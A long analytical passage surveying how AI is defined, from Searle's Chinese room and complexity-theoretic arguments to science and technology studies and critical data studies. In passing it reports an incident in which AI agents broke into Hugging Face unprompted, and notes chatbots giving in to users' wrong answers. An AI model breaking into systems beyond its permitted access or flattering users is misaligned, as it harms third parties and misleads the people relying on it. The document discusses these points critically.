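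One common reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. A defender can say that his head would then contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. Searle calls this absurd and adds that the same reasoning would credit his stomach with understanding, since one can also describe digestion as information processing. The stomach argument is weaker than he thinks, because no description of digestion would yield sensible answers to questions about hamburgers. But the defender's only evidence for the second system is its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

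If general intelligence requires understanding, Searle's argument contradicts Newell and Simon's claim that a physical symbol system is sufficient for it. If he is right, carrying out a program's steps is not enough to make something a mind, although he allows that an artificial machine with the causal powers of a brain could think. Weak AI covers any program used to study thinking, however badly it performs. It leaves out the benefits program and the credit score, which nobody offers as theories of how officials or bank managers think.

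### Can engineers build human-like thinking from data?

Van Rooij and colleagues want to return to something like weak AI. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, or that scientists can usefully understand it as one. They reject what they call makeism, the belief that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it is enough to explain it. Their most ambitious argument is a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but requires an impractical amount of resources as cases get larger.

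The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can repeatedly sample error-free data, each item pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, present or future, as long as the resulting program fits in her computer's memory. The standard for success is very low. If people might show two of eight possible behaviours in a given situation, a random guess is human-like a quarter of the time. Her program only has to beat that by a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex. If the margin is 1/n for a situation that takes n bits to describe, 26 per cent is enough at 100 bits. Her method doesn't have to produce such a program every time.

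The argument then runs as follows.

1. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver can sample strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to say which.
2. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
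3. Test the program that the method produces on fresh strings, repeat the process several times and keep the best result. If a perfect program exists, the method should find one that beats chance. If none exists, nothing it finds can beat chance noticeably.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so there is no such method.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for a large family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

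Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human but doesn't approximate human behaviour. They object in particular to psychologists who treat these systems as models of the mind or use them in experiments in place of human participants.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, places the error in step 2 above. A method for learning human behaviour has to work only on human behaviour, but the proof needs it to work on whatever data the puzzle supplies. Human behaviour has a lot of structure; people's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. If the proof were sound, one could replace "human behaviour" with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify them, which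 computers learned to do more than a decade ago. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Guerzhoy adds that every learning method favours some patterns over others, which can make a problem easy even when a blind search would fail. He also considers whether someone might repair the proof by arguing that, since people can carry out algorithms, some of their behaviour may be as hard to learn as the puzzle. But people usually work through long algorithms on paper, and learning may be easier if the data include the written steps. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is feasible.

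His objection seems right. Without a link to human behaviour in particular, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that nobody who calls human-like AI inevitable has a method guaranteed to produce it. A repaired proof would also show less about machine ability than their phrase "human-like or human-level" suggests. Ingenia's program counts as successful if it does what a person might do, so a program that found a mathematical proof no person would have thought of would count as a failure.

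*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the more radical claim that general intelligence in machines is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems involved. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that it is possible in principle and deny only that anyone can achieve it in practice.

Van Rooij and colleagues can make their case for AI as a theoretical tool without the theorem, because they have a better argument. Many procedures can sort a list. One swaps neighbouring items until none are out of place, and another inserts each item where it belongs in a growing sorted list. Both produce the same list, so the result doesn't reveal which procedure was used. Likewise, a chatbot that answered every question exactly as a person would could still arrive at its answers quite differently. Van Rooij and colleagues would rather use computation to check theories, which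 doesn't require building a mind. If a theory requires the brain to solve a problem that no brain could solve in a reasonable time, the theory needs revision.

### AI as a relation

Olivia Guest, who co-wrote that paper, has since defined AI as a relation between people and technology rather than something inside the machine. Her *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026) applies the term to any such relation in which an artefact appears to do some part of human cognitive labour, however small.

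To apply the definition, she first asks whether the artefact has such a relation to human thinking. If it does, the relation is AI. She then asks how the relation affects people. Replacement is neutral and typically leaves their skills as they were. Enhancement is beneficial. Displacement is harmful, because people lose skills or never acquire them, and it tends to hide the labour of the people who keep the system working. The table gives some of her examples, with several labels taken from the 2025 preprint of the article.

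| Artefact | Human counterpart | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus | Mental arithmetic | Enhancement | Users gain a new skill and improve their mental arithmetic |
| Alarm clock | The knocker-upper, who woke people for a living | Replacement | It takes over the job, though it can't make sure the sleeper gets up |
| Camera | Human vision | Enhancement | It does no harm to eyesight and helps people remember |
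| Calculator used by a young child | Learning to add | Displacement | The child avoids learning arithmetic |
| Chatbot | Companionship | Displacement | An object takes the place of friends |

Guest's definition deliberately includes clocks, calculators and thermostats. Under it, hype and fashion no longer decide what counts as AI. It also avoids the moving frontier, because programs don't drop out of the category when they stop being new. It extends the history of AI back to astrolabes and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for modelling the heavens. Guest makes finer distinctions in the second step, where she asks who gains and who loses.

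Searle also rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats could have beliefs, replying that any theory of mind that can't distinguish people from thermostats is false. This objection doesn't apply to Guest's definition, because it attributes nothing mental to the thermostat and holds that people do all the thinking.

A regulator could not work with this scope, because a law that required every supplier of AI to keep records and assess risks would apply to the makers of alarm clocks. Narrowing the law to displacement would not help much, because displacement depends on how a product is used. The same calculator displaces a child's learning and does an accountant no harm, and the manufacturer doesn't know which of them will buy it. Inspectors might also disagree about how to classify a given use. Guest herself describes the calculator's relation to adults as probably enhancement in one passage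 and as neutral overall in another, while the preprint's table lists it as replacement.

Engineers have a different problem with the definition, which doesn't cover how to build a system or whether it works well. The labels for the types also contain a judgement. Guest classes the use of a large language model for essay writing as displacement without distinguishing between users, but by her reasoning about calculators, the classification might differ for a practised writer and a pupil who has never written an essay.

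### The chess program again

Guest explicitly counts chess-playing algorithms as AI, whether or not they are the latest kind, because people would otherwise have to work out the moves themselves. They are also AI under the textbook's standard model, but there the reason is that they pursue an objective, which would be true even if no human had ever played chess.

The two definitions give different results for the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that toured from the late eighteenth century and seemed to play chess by clockwork while a person hidden inside chose the moves. An engineer would call it a fraud, but it counts as AI under the wording of Guest's definition because the machine appeared to do the thinking.

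The definitions also disagree about whether the way a program is used can change its classification. A beginner who practises against the chess program may become a better player, which looks like enhancement. A tournament player who secretly copies its moves learns nothing and cheats the opponent, which looks like displacement. The textbook's definition treats both cases the same because the program is the same.

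## Science and technology studies: AI as something made in practice

Guest defines AI by the relation between an artefact and its users, but she offers a test that anyone can apply to a particular artefact. Most scholars in science and technology studies (STS), who study how people make, use and interpret scientific knowledge and technologies, don't offer such a test. They ask how people came to call some systems AI and what effects the name has had.

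On the moving-frontier usage, the chess program stopped being AI although nobody had changed its code. This is a nuisance for a computer scientist who wants a stable definition, but an STS scholar takes it as evidence that the program's status as AI depended partly on the funders, journalists and researchers who applied the label and later dropped it. A definition based only on the program's properties would leave out their role.

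*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) summarises a vocabulary that the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker developed to describe how technologies take shape. A new technology goes through a period of interpretive flexibility, when different groups want it to solve different problems and so disagree about which version works. The period ends in closure, when the groups with influence treat the problem as solved. The version that wins may not be the best one. Sometimes people reach closure by redefining the problem to fit a solution they already have.

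Some scholars think this has happened to intelligence itself. *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI* describes a tradition of competitions, demonstrations and product launches, going back to the Turing test, whose main effect has been to redefine intelligence in favour of the newest machines and their owners. This is too strong as a general claim. The match against Kasparov was a spectacle, but it also answered the factual question of whether a machine could beat the best human player.

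Some scholars in the field do say what computers can and can't do. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that computers won't be able to mimic human performance until they can be embedded in social life. Chatbots now mimic much of that performance. Collins could reply that training on the writing of millions of people is a kind of embedding, but that would make his condition much easier to meet than it sounded.

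### Woolgar's question and Agre's attempt at reform

In 1985 AI mostly meant expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from specialists such as doctors or geologists. Sociologists had said a lot about how such machines affected people, and in *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985) Steve Woolgar asked whether sociology could also study the machines themselves. He surveyed discussions of AI and expert systems to find out what the participants presumed about the difference between human behaviour and AI. He found that they had a restricted view of what sociology was competent to deal with and used a marked rhetoric of progress. His survey treated the line between human and machine as something people draw in argument, so a sociologist can study it without first deciding where it belongs.

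Philip Agre studied the same line from inside the field. He earned his doctorate at MIT in 1988, after years in its AI laboratory, and later became a social scientist. He concluded that AI researchers spent little time on whether machines can think, and instead built programs whose workings people could describe with words for the mind, such as "plan", "know" and "decide". By this account, a program becomes AI partly through how its builders describe it. The makers of the benefits program can describe the same code as checking a list of conditions or as reasoning about a claimant's entitlement, and only the second description makes it sound like AI.

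Agre thought these words influenced AI researchers in ways they didn't notice. "Plan" had an exact technical meaning, a data structure that a program carries out step by step, and a loose meaning that covered any orderly behaviour. When a critic said that people don't get through an ordinary day by executing plans in the technical sense, AI researchers heard the absurd claim that people's behaviour has no order. The critic's point was almost impossible to express in their language. Agre thought the vagueness also stopped the researchers themselves from imagining alternatives, and he didn't accuse them of deception.

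For a couple of years Agre wrote down small events from his own life, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed up, and noticed how seldom he was following a plan. He then worked with his fellow student David Chapman on programs that improvised. One of them, Pengi, played a video game by responding to what was happening on the screen. Agre later judged that Pengi had kept one of the assumptions he wanted to remove, because it had a view of its whole world from above, which a person washing up does not have. Many other researchers took up Pengi, and Agre suspected that the US military's new interest in autonomous battlefield robots had something to do with this.

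Colleagues told Agre that if his ideas were better, he should write a program that beat theirs. He came to think this demand was unfair because it made him state his disagreement in the terms he disagreed with. But he also gave up hope of a fresh start and recommended what he called a critical technical practice, in which the same person builds systems and examines the assumptions behind them. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, interprets this proposal as treating AI as philosophy in mathematical form, shaped by historically contingent metaphors. Agre drew on Martin Heidegger's distinction between using a tool, as a carpenter does while hardly noticing it, and stopping to inspect it as an object. He wanted AI to begin with tools in use.

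*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) points out a limit of Agre's critique, which addressed the AI of the 1980s and 1990s. That research aimed to discover the mechanisms of thought, whereas machine learning since then has aimed to get particular tasks done. His observation about words still applies, since companies now describe their products as agents that reason. But it may be less forceful now, because a system that writes out a list of steps, works through them for a day and revises the list when something fails is planning in a fairly ordinary sense of the word.

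### Suchman's argument against the thing called AI

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, did her doctoral research among engineers at a Xerox laboratory in the 1980s and, like Agre, criticised the idea that plans control action. Her more recent work is about the term "AI" itself. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023), she asks how people came to accept without controversy that AI is a thing, even as they argue about it.

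She starts from the claim that the term "AI" suggests one definite thing when there isn't one. She had made this point two years earlier in *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which responded to a report by a US government commission on AI and national security. The report opened by promising that AI technologies would be the most powerful tools in generations. Suchman answered that technologists use "AI" as a convenient and "highly saleable" shorthand for a group of statistical techniques, and that the term "falsely implies something singular and unprecedented".

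Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, divide this claim into three. "AI" is referentially indeterminate because speakers shift between its several meanings. It is conceptually indeterminate because nobody has found conditions for being AI that everyone accepts. It is ontologically indeterminate if the things under the label share no common nature and are grouped only by history and commercial convention. They note that none of these entails the others. A committee trying to repair the term could therefore stipulate exact conditions and still group things that have little in common.

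Suchman also argues that the term's vagueness serves the people who promote AI. In a passage quoted by the blogger Stephen Downes, she writes that commentators, policy makers and members of the public who aren't sure what the term refers to "are left to assume that others know what it is". Luccioni and LaCroix give an example from the debate about energy. In a 2026 interview, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the world would use much more fossil fuel over the next few years, and also that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs that help most with climate modelling, new materials and wildlife monitoring are mainly small predictive ones, while large language models drive the construction of data centres, so Huang's advice is persuasive only if the two kinds of program are the same thing.

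The example shows that promoters benefit from a vague term, but not that they keep it vague on purpose. A vague term can also benefit other people. STS scholars themselves describe "boundary objects", which let groups cooperate even though each group understands the object differently.

Suchman argues that treating AI as one stable thing makes it easier to invest in the techniques that go by that name. Debates about whether AI will save or ruin the world strengthen this impression, because both sides assume that such a thing exists and acts. Critics who don't question this assumption therefore risk helping to reproduce it. Similarly, eighteenth-century chemists who argued about how much phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, a metal contained kept the idea of phlogiston in circulation. It disappeared only when others denied that phlogiston existed and named the gases involved.

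Luccioni and LaCroix extend the point to street protest, describing placards that combine killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. They argue that such protests support the companies' picture of AI as a single, powerful agent. They add that the leaders of AI companies are among those warning most loudly of catastrophe, and they treat these warnings as marketing. They claim more than their evidence supports. Some of the best-known warnings come from researchers who have nothing to sell, and a warning can be both profitable and true. Nor does anyone seem to have measured how much investment depends on what critics say. Investors have more direct reasons to put money into AI, including what the products can now do.

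Suchman doesn't deny that the techniques exist or are spreading, but she concludes that analysts should pay closer attention to where they operate, whose interests they serve, what exactly they consist of and what effects they have. In her working description, as quoted by Downes, "AI" can stand for the currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets by adjusting parameters in response to feedback. The chatbot fits this description, as does the part of the number-plate reader that recognises characters, though not the part that looks them up in a list. The benefits program and the chess program don't fit. The credit score's method fits, but few people would call logistic regression currently dominant.

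The word "currently" limits Suchman's description to how people use the term now, so it will go out of date. A similar description from 1985 would have covered expert systems and excluded almost everything in hers. She can accept that because she needs the description only to show what people are talking about before she replaces the term with something more specific.

Some people have followed the advice. In March 2022 the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022), by the center's director, explains the decision through Turing's paper on the imitation game. *AI Automatons* (2025), a study of systems that imitate people, follows a milder version of the advice and keeps "AI" in its title. Citing Suchman, it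 sets aside claims about what such systems can do in general and examines the choices their designers make.

### Where the number-plate reader ends

An analyst who names a technique, a place and an effect still has to decide how much of the place to include. The usual unit of analysis in STS is the sociotechnical system, a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work. Selbst and colleagues use the example of a mobile phone, which can't make a call without masts, electricity, a network operator, regulators and someone to answer, even though it seems self-contained.

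Computer scientists learn early to treat a program as a black box, defined by its inputs and outputs. Writing for researchers who try to make machine learning fair, Selbst and colleagues distinguish three ways of drawing the box's boundary. In the algorithmic frame, researchers ask how well the outputs match the labels in the data. In the data frame, they also ask whether the inputs and labels are skewed. In the sociotechnical frame, they also include the decisions of the people who use the outputs.

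One example is a program that estimates the risk that a defendant won't return to court. Its makers might guarantee that racial disparities in treatment will stay below some percentage if the court follows the recommended thresholds. But judges make the decisions, and they sometimes follow the score, ignore it, or depart from it in biased ways. The guarantee may then be false even though the program works as designed.

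The number-plate reader has the same structure. Suppose a city's cameras read 100,000 plates a day and the software gets 99 per cent of them right. Of the 1,000 plates it misreads, one in fifty happens to match an entry on the police list of stolen cars, which produces 20 false alerts. Another 20 alerts come from cars that really are on the list, but the police have already returned five of these to their owners and nobody has updated the list. Of the day's 40 alerts, 15 concern stolen cars.

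If officers stop every car that triggers an alert, they make 25 wrong stops out of 40. If they first compare the photograph with the text of the alert, they catch the misreadings and make five wrong stops out of 20. The software is 99 per cent accurate in both cases. The remaining five wrong stops result from clerical errors, which a perfect camera wouldn't prevent.

Fairness can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the software produces equal numbers of false alerts in two districts, but officers check the photographs in only one. The maker can truthfully say that the software treats both districts alike, even though officers stop drivers because of misreadings only in the district where they don't check the photographs.

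Where the system ends depends on what someone wants to claim about it. Someone who claims that the reader is 99 per cent accurate need only include the camera software. Anyone who claims that an alert means a stolen car has to include the list and the people who maintain it. A police chief who claims that the scheme rarely troubles innocent drivers has to include the officer at the roadside. The system could also include the committee that chose the camera sites, but Selbst and colleagues concede that including everyone would lose the benefits of abstraction. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and stating which parts are included.

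They call leaving out the user the "framing trap", one of five errors designers make by abstracting too much. The table applies all five to the number-plate reader.

| Trap | What designers overlook | With the number-plate reader |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold | They test the software and ignore the list and the officers |
| Portability | A tool made for one setting can mislead or do harm in another | A reader made for car parks, where a mistake means a wrong bill, triggers police stops |
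| Formalism | Mathematics can't express everything that "fair" means | Equal error rates don't show that an officer had lawful grounds for a stop |
| Ripple effect | A new tool changes how people behave | Officers stop checking photographs, and thieves copy the plates of similar cars |
| Solutionism | The best answer may not be a technology | A clerk who keeps the list up to date might do more good than a better camera |

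Selbst and colleagues support several of these with older STS studies. On portability, they cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who found that light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa because the engineers hadn't considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity. On ripple effects, they cite the sociologist Steve Barley, who watched two otherwise identical hospitals acquire CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians there were already competing for authority, and when the scanners arrived they began to fight over who would run them and who would read the scans.

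This analysis does not settle whether the number-plate reader is AI, because it also applies to the benefits program, generators and phones. The concept of a sociotechnical system is meant to specify what an investigator should examine, whether or not the technology is called AI, and it would be far too broad as a definition of AI.

### Can anyone regulate or measure a category with no edges?

A legislator may reasonably complain that STS scholars undermine the term "AI" without offering a definition that a statute could use. Luccioni and LaCroix accept part of this complaint. They say that if "AI" doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail".

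Legislators can define a category for their own purposes even if it doesn't exist in nature. "Weed" isn't a botanical kind, and what counts as one depends on who owns the garden, but Britain's Weeds Act of 1959 works by listing five plants. Suchman and her allies recommend the same approach for AI, naming the particular things one is worried about. Williams and Winters (2025) make this case to policy makers in *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, on behalf of two American advocacy groups. Luccioni and LaCroix add that much existing law, such as negligence and consumer protection law, applies to companies whether or not their products are AI.

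Luccioni and LaCroix apply this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. They object that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made a company's security failure look like an unpredictable quirk of the technology. *Creating certainty where there is none* finds the same pattern in the public statements of influential technology commentators, who ascribe agency to AI and obscure the people who develop it. The objection is right about responsibility, since the company chose how to run its tests. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to prevent the next incident, because nobody told the agents to break in, and explaining why they did requires studying the agents.

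Lists also go out of date, and suppliers can design around them. A law on number-plate recognition wouldn't cover a camera that identifies cars by their dents and bumper stickers. Luccioni and LaCroix point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Its members adopted it while the science was still changing, and scientific panels kept proposing amendments for decades. Legislators may not revise a list of computing techniques as diligently, and the techniques change faster.

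The specific approach makes individual systems easier to test but makes it harder to measure how widely AI is used. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* compares a contract that asks for a system to "see an apple" with one that specifies the image conditions, the performance threshold and the tolerable error. A police force could likewise require a plate reader to identify 98 per cent of plates on moving cars at night, and an inspector could test whether it does. A statistical office could not use such specifications to count the firms that use AI. It could ask firms separately about image recognition, translation and so on, but it would have to give up the single figure that ministers like to quote.

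The other objection is that a method built on particular places may overlook what general-purpose models have in common. Suppose one researcher studies a chatbot in a hospital and another studies one in a school, and both find that it gives in too easily when a user insists on a wrong answer. Each may blame the institution, although both chatbots run on the same large language model. Suchman's own generalisations also fit some current systems better than others. In a conversation recorded in the AI Now Institute's *What is AI?*, she says that machine learning works over a closed world of data, whereas action takes place in an open one, and that people have to fill the gaps between them. That still describes many warehouses well, but not agents that gain access to another company's computers.

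Her advice allows generalising as long as people say what they are generalising about, and "large language models" is already far more specific than "AI". *(Un)stable diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024), which belongs to the critical tradition, generalises in this way. It argues that the large models behind products such as ChatGPT all depend on public data, without which no one could train them, and on publicity, without which the companies probably couldn't pay for the computing. Researchers could generalise at the same level about a shared tendency among these models to give in to users. Neither study would include the benefits program, which has no training data and doesn't converse with users.

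## Critical data studies: AI as data, labour and a market label

Critical data studies examines who collects data, who profits from it and whom institutions classify with it. The benefits program does not learn from data, but it keeps a file on every claimant, and a scholar in this field would start with those files. The field has borrowed a lot from STS, and the two differ mainly in where an investigation begins. With the number-plate reader, an STS scholar might begin with the officer at the roadside, whose habits determine how often the police stop the wrong driver. Even if the software never misread a plate, a critical data scholar would ask who keeps the record of 100,000 plates a day, who can search it, and which neighbourhoods have the cameras.

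### From big data to AI

The field grew out of arguments about "big data", a fashionable term in the early 2010s. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) pointed out that size did not set big data apart, since all the Twitter messages on a topic may be a much smaller data set than a census, which nobody called big data. They defined big data as a combination of technology for gathering and linking large data sets, analysis used to support economic, social or legal claims, and mythology, meaning the widespread belief that large data sets offer a higher kind of knowledge, "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". Definitions of a technology don't usually include what people believe about it, but later writers in the field have included such beliefs in their definitions of AI.

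They also warned that anyone who searches enough data will find meaningless patterns. One researcher demonstrated this by finding a strong correlation between the American S&P 500 share index and butter production in Bangladesh.

Iliadis and Russo, in *Critical Data Studies*, credit the geographers Dalton and Thatcher with the first explicit call for a field of that name, in 2014. In their Society and Space essay, *What does a critical data studies look like*, Dalton and Thatcher set out the field's questions as "Whose data? On what terms? To what ends?" They argue that data is never raw, because someone has always decided what to record. Three people who "like" the same Facebook post may feel agreement, irony or pity, but the database stores the same thing for each of them. People who never tweet don't appear in a study of Twitter. Kitchin and Lauriault (2014), in *Towards Critical Data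 Studies*, built on the essay and set out a fuller programme covering how people produce, organise, analyse and use data.

Dalton and Thatcher expected the phrase "big data" to fade as the practice became ordinary, just as "e-commerce" faded once everyone shopped online. "Big data" did fade, and much of the field moved on to AI.

### What AI is made of

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes AI as "both embodied and material" and lists what goes into it: natural resources, fuel, human labour, infrastructure, logistics, histories and classifications. The book grew out of a smaller project. In 2016 Crawford and Vladan Joler began a diagram of everything it takes to make an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, work, which took them two years. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that they soon had to include the mines, smelters, chip factories and shipping routes, as well as the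 dumps in Malaysia, Ghana and Pakistan where old devices end up. *Atlas of AI* does the same for the whole industry.

In *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford uses "machine learning" for the techniques and "AI" for "the massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital". She also calls AI a "registry of power", because building it at scale is so expensive that the resulting systems serve those who already have capital.

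Her best argument for defining AI this way is that every definition affects what people notice. Russell and Norvig's agent, which takes the best possible action, sounds like something a court or a hospital ought to trust. A definition that mentions only algorithms makes technical progress look like the only thing that matters and leaves out the electricity bill. A definition by inputs draws attention to the miners, the power stations and the people who label the data.

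But many other industries use the same inputs. Electric cars need lithium, clothing companies rely on badly paid workers whom customers never see, and video streaming needs data centres. Bender cites an estimate that data centres used 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and notes that this covers every use of them. So the list of inputs describes AI but doesn't distinguish it from other industries. Crawford could reply that she is writing about an industry and doesn't need a test for what counts as AI, just as a historian of the oil companies doesn't need to define a hydrocarbon. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a particular program is AI.

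Her slogan that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent" is weaker than the account behind it. "Artificial" ordinarily means made by people, and an artificial lake contains real water. The mines and workers show that AI is material, but it can still be artificial. In the interview, she based "nor intelligent" on the claim that AI is only statistical analysis at scale.

Yet the book opens with Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading tiny changes in his questioners' posture and faces. Crawford complains that nobody recognised the intelligence Hans did have. Treating language models with the same generosity would mean looking at what they can do before ruling out intelligence because of how they work.

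### The rebranding of big data

Katz (2017), in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, criticizes the label "AI", arguing that technology companies had promoted big data analysis for years and then renamed it AI. Katz, a biologist at Harvard when he wrote the paper, counted mentions of both phrases in academic and news sources from 1980 to 2016. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" surged in the mid-1980s, picked up again in the late 2000s and rose most sharply in 2013, after "big data" had become popular.

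Katz also looked at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The share of its papers that mentioned artificial intelligence roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015, although older parts of AI, such as knowledge representation, were not a focus there. He lists eleven academics from this community who went to run research laboratories at Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Uber and Twitter, each with between 5 and 58 papers at the conference.

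Katz thinks the new name has political uses. If people believe that AI runs a court, a complaint about the court turns into a technical question about an algorithm. Critics of sentencing software, for example, may end up arguing about bias in the program instead of how many people the state imprisons.

The counts support the claim that people who had been doing statistical learning began to call it AI. They are weaker evidence that companies caused this, because mentions at the conference were rising well before 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton went to Google and Yann LeCun to Facebook. A simpler explanation for the excitement is that in 2012 Hinton and two of his students showed that a large neural network trained on ImageNet could recognise objects far better than its rivals.

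Katz accepts that better computing played a part but finds it an insufficient explanation. He quotes the computer scientist Seymour Papert, who said in 1988 that an earlier revival of neural networks needed a "sociological explanation" as well as a technical one. The two explanations could both be true, since good results gave companies a reason to hire researchers, and the hiring gave journalists something to report. But the idea that AI is just big data under a new name is less convincing now that AI systems can write programs on request, which no big data product offered in 2012.

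### Does "AI" name anything?

Bender makes a broader version of the argument, which doesn't depend on who chose the label. She lists programs that people call AI, including ones that predict the shape of proteins, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of the same person, or supposedly recognise criminals by their faces. The protein predictor works very well, while the criminal detector rests on the discredited idea that faces reveal character. Because both are called AI, the seller of the criminal detector benefits from the protein predictor's success.

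Chatbots add to this effect. Bender explains that people understand language by imagining what its author meant, and do so automatically even when a machine produced the words. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to his chatbot ELIZA in private. Bender calls this a parlor trick and says that makers of quite different products benefit from the impression it leaves.

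Her case rests partly on the claim that the systems are unrelated and "all purpose-built". That claim is too strong even for the older systems. She notes in the same article that developers can apply one kind of algorithm to many kinds of data, although each resulting system does a single job. The protein predictor, the Go player and the face matcher are all neural networks fitted to data, so they share a method, but a good result for one is no reason to trust another.

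The claim does not hold at all for the models behind current chatbots, because one model can do many of these jobs and also prove theorems. Someone who says that AI is good at both translation and mathematics may now be correctly describing a single product.

Bender replies that developers infer a model's abilities from a limited set of tests, and that people who see reasoning in the output may be reading it into a likely sequence of words. This is a fair warning about a pleasant conversation or a high test score. It doesn't apply to a proof that a proof-checking program accepts, because the check doesn't depend on anyone seeing reasoning in the text. A model that produces such a proof has proved the theorem, whether or not it understands it.

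So "general-purpose model" names something definite, but "AI" still covers both those models and the face matcher. Some scholars look elsewhere for what AI systems have in common. An article for political scientists in the newsletter Programmable Mutter treats AI as a technology of governance that can classify information at scale, and asks how it affects markets, bureaucracy and democracy. That description fits the face matcher and the credit score, but fits a chess program less well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* treats current generative systems as a real social technology, but calls it a scandal that a 1990s dream of superhuman machines still shapes the debate. A scholar can therefore think that the technology is something definite and that the industry's story about it is false.

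### Does the label mislead anyone?

Even if the label covers very different things, it does harm only if it changes what people believe or buy. Bender reports that AI companies received 64 per cent of the money that went to American start-ups in the first half of 2025. That shows how much investors want AI, but they might want it for what it does rather than for the label.

A better test would change the words and keep the product the same. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) came close. Druga and colleagues asked 954 people about invented "AI" systems, randomly giving each person a description in either human-like or plain terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the systems with human-like descriptions. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and type of human-like wording. The study did not vary the term "AI" itself, and it measured trust in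 imaginary products rather than purchases of real ones. The result still suggests that critics overestimate how easily wording alone wins people over.

Regulators have acted against firms that falsely claim to use AI, which suggests that the label has value. But it can also spread a bad reputation among the technologies that share it. During the AI winters, researchers dropped the term because it put funders off, and hospital staff who have read about chatbots inventing citations may now distrust software that only analyses scans.

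A broad term doesn't have to mislead. "Transport" covers both bicycles and container ships, but buyers don't confuse them because the differences are easy to see. A council official buying AI usually can't see such differences, and the danger is greatest for buyers who can't inspect the product. Bender's advice to say which technology is under discussion and give a working definition for the purpose at hand is useful for them. People can follow it and still use the term "AI".

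The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to keep the term "AI". Bender quotes the three questions they use to decide whether something is AI. The first is whether a person would need creative effort or training to do the task. The second is whether the system's behaviour emerged indirectly, for instance from examples, or a developer specified it in code. The third is whether the system makes decisions more or less autonomously, with some flexibility.

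Ali Alkhatib, a critic of automated decisions whom Bender also quotes, thinks these are the wrong questions. He defines AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised power. He says the people it affects can recognise it by how it takes decisions away from them.

The benefits program does badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's questions because officials specified its behaviour themselves, but it could easily count as AI under Alkhatib's definition if the office uses it to stop caseworkers from exercising judgement. If a tenants' union fitted a model to eviction records to predict which landlords are likely to evict next, Narayanan and Kapoor could call that AI, but Alkhatib's wording seems to exclude it.

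This is a serious problem, because if AI is oppressive by definition, no evidence about a particular system could show otherwise. His definition is also hard to reconcile with the field's early work. Dalton and Thatcher argued for "counter-data", projects that use data against those who usually control it, and warned that rejecting big data outright would rule out such projects.

### AI as a word about the future

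The dispute about whether AI exists matters less to scholars who study what people do by talking about it. *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025) takes its approach from the historian Reinhart Koselleck's idea of "mobilising concepts", terms such as "socialism" in the nineteenth century that describe a future and help to bring it about. These concepts are open to dispute because people want different futures.

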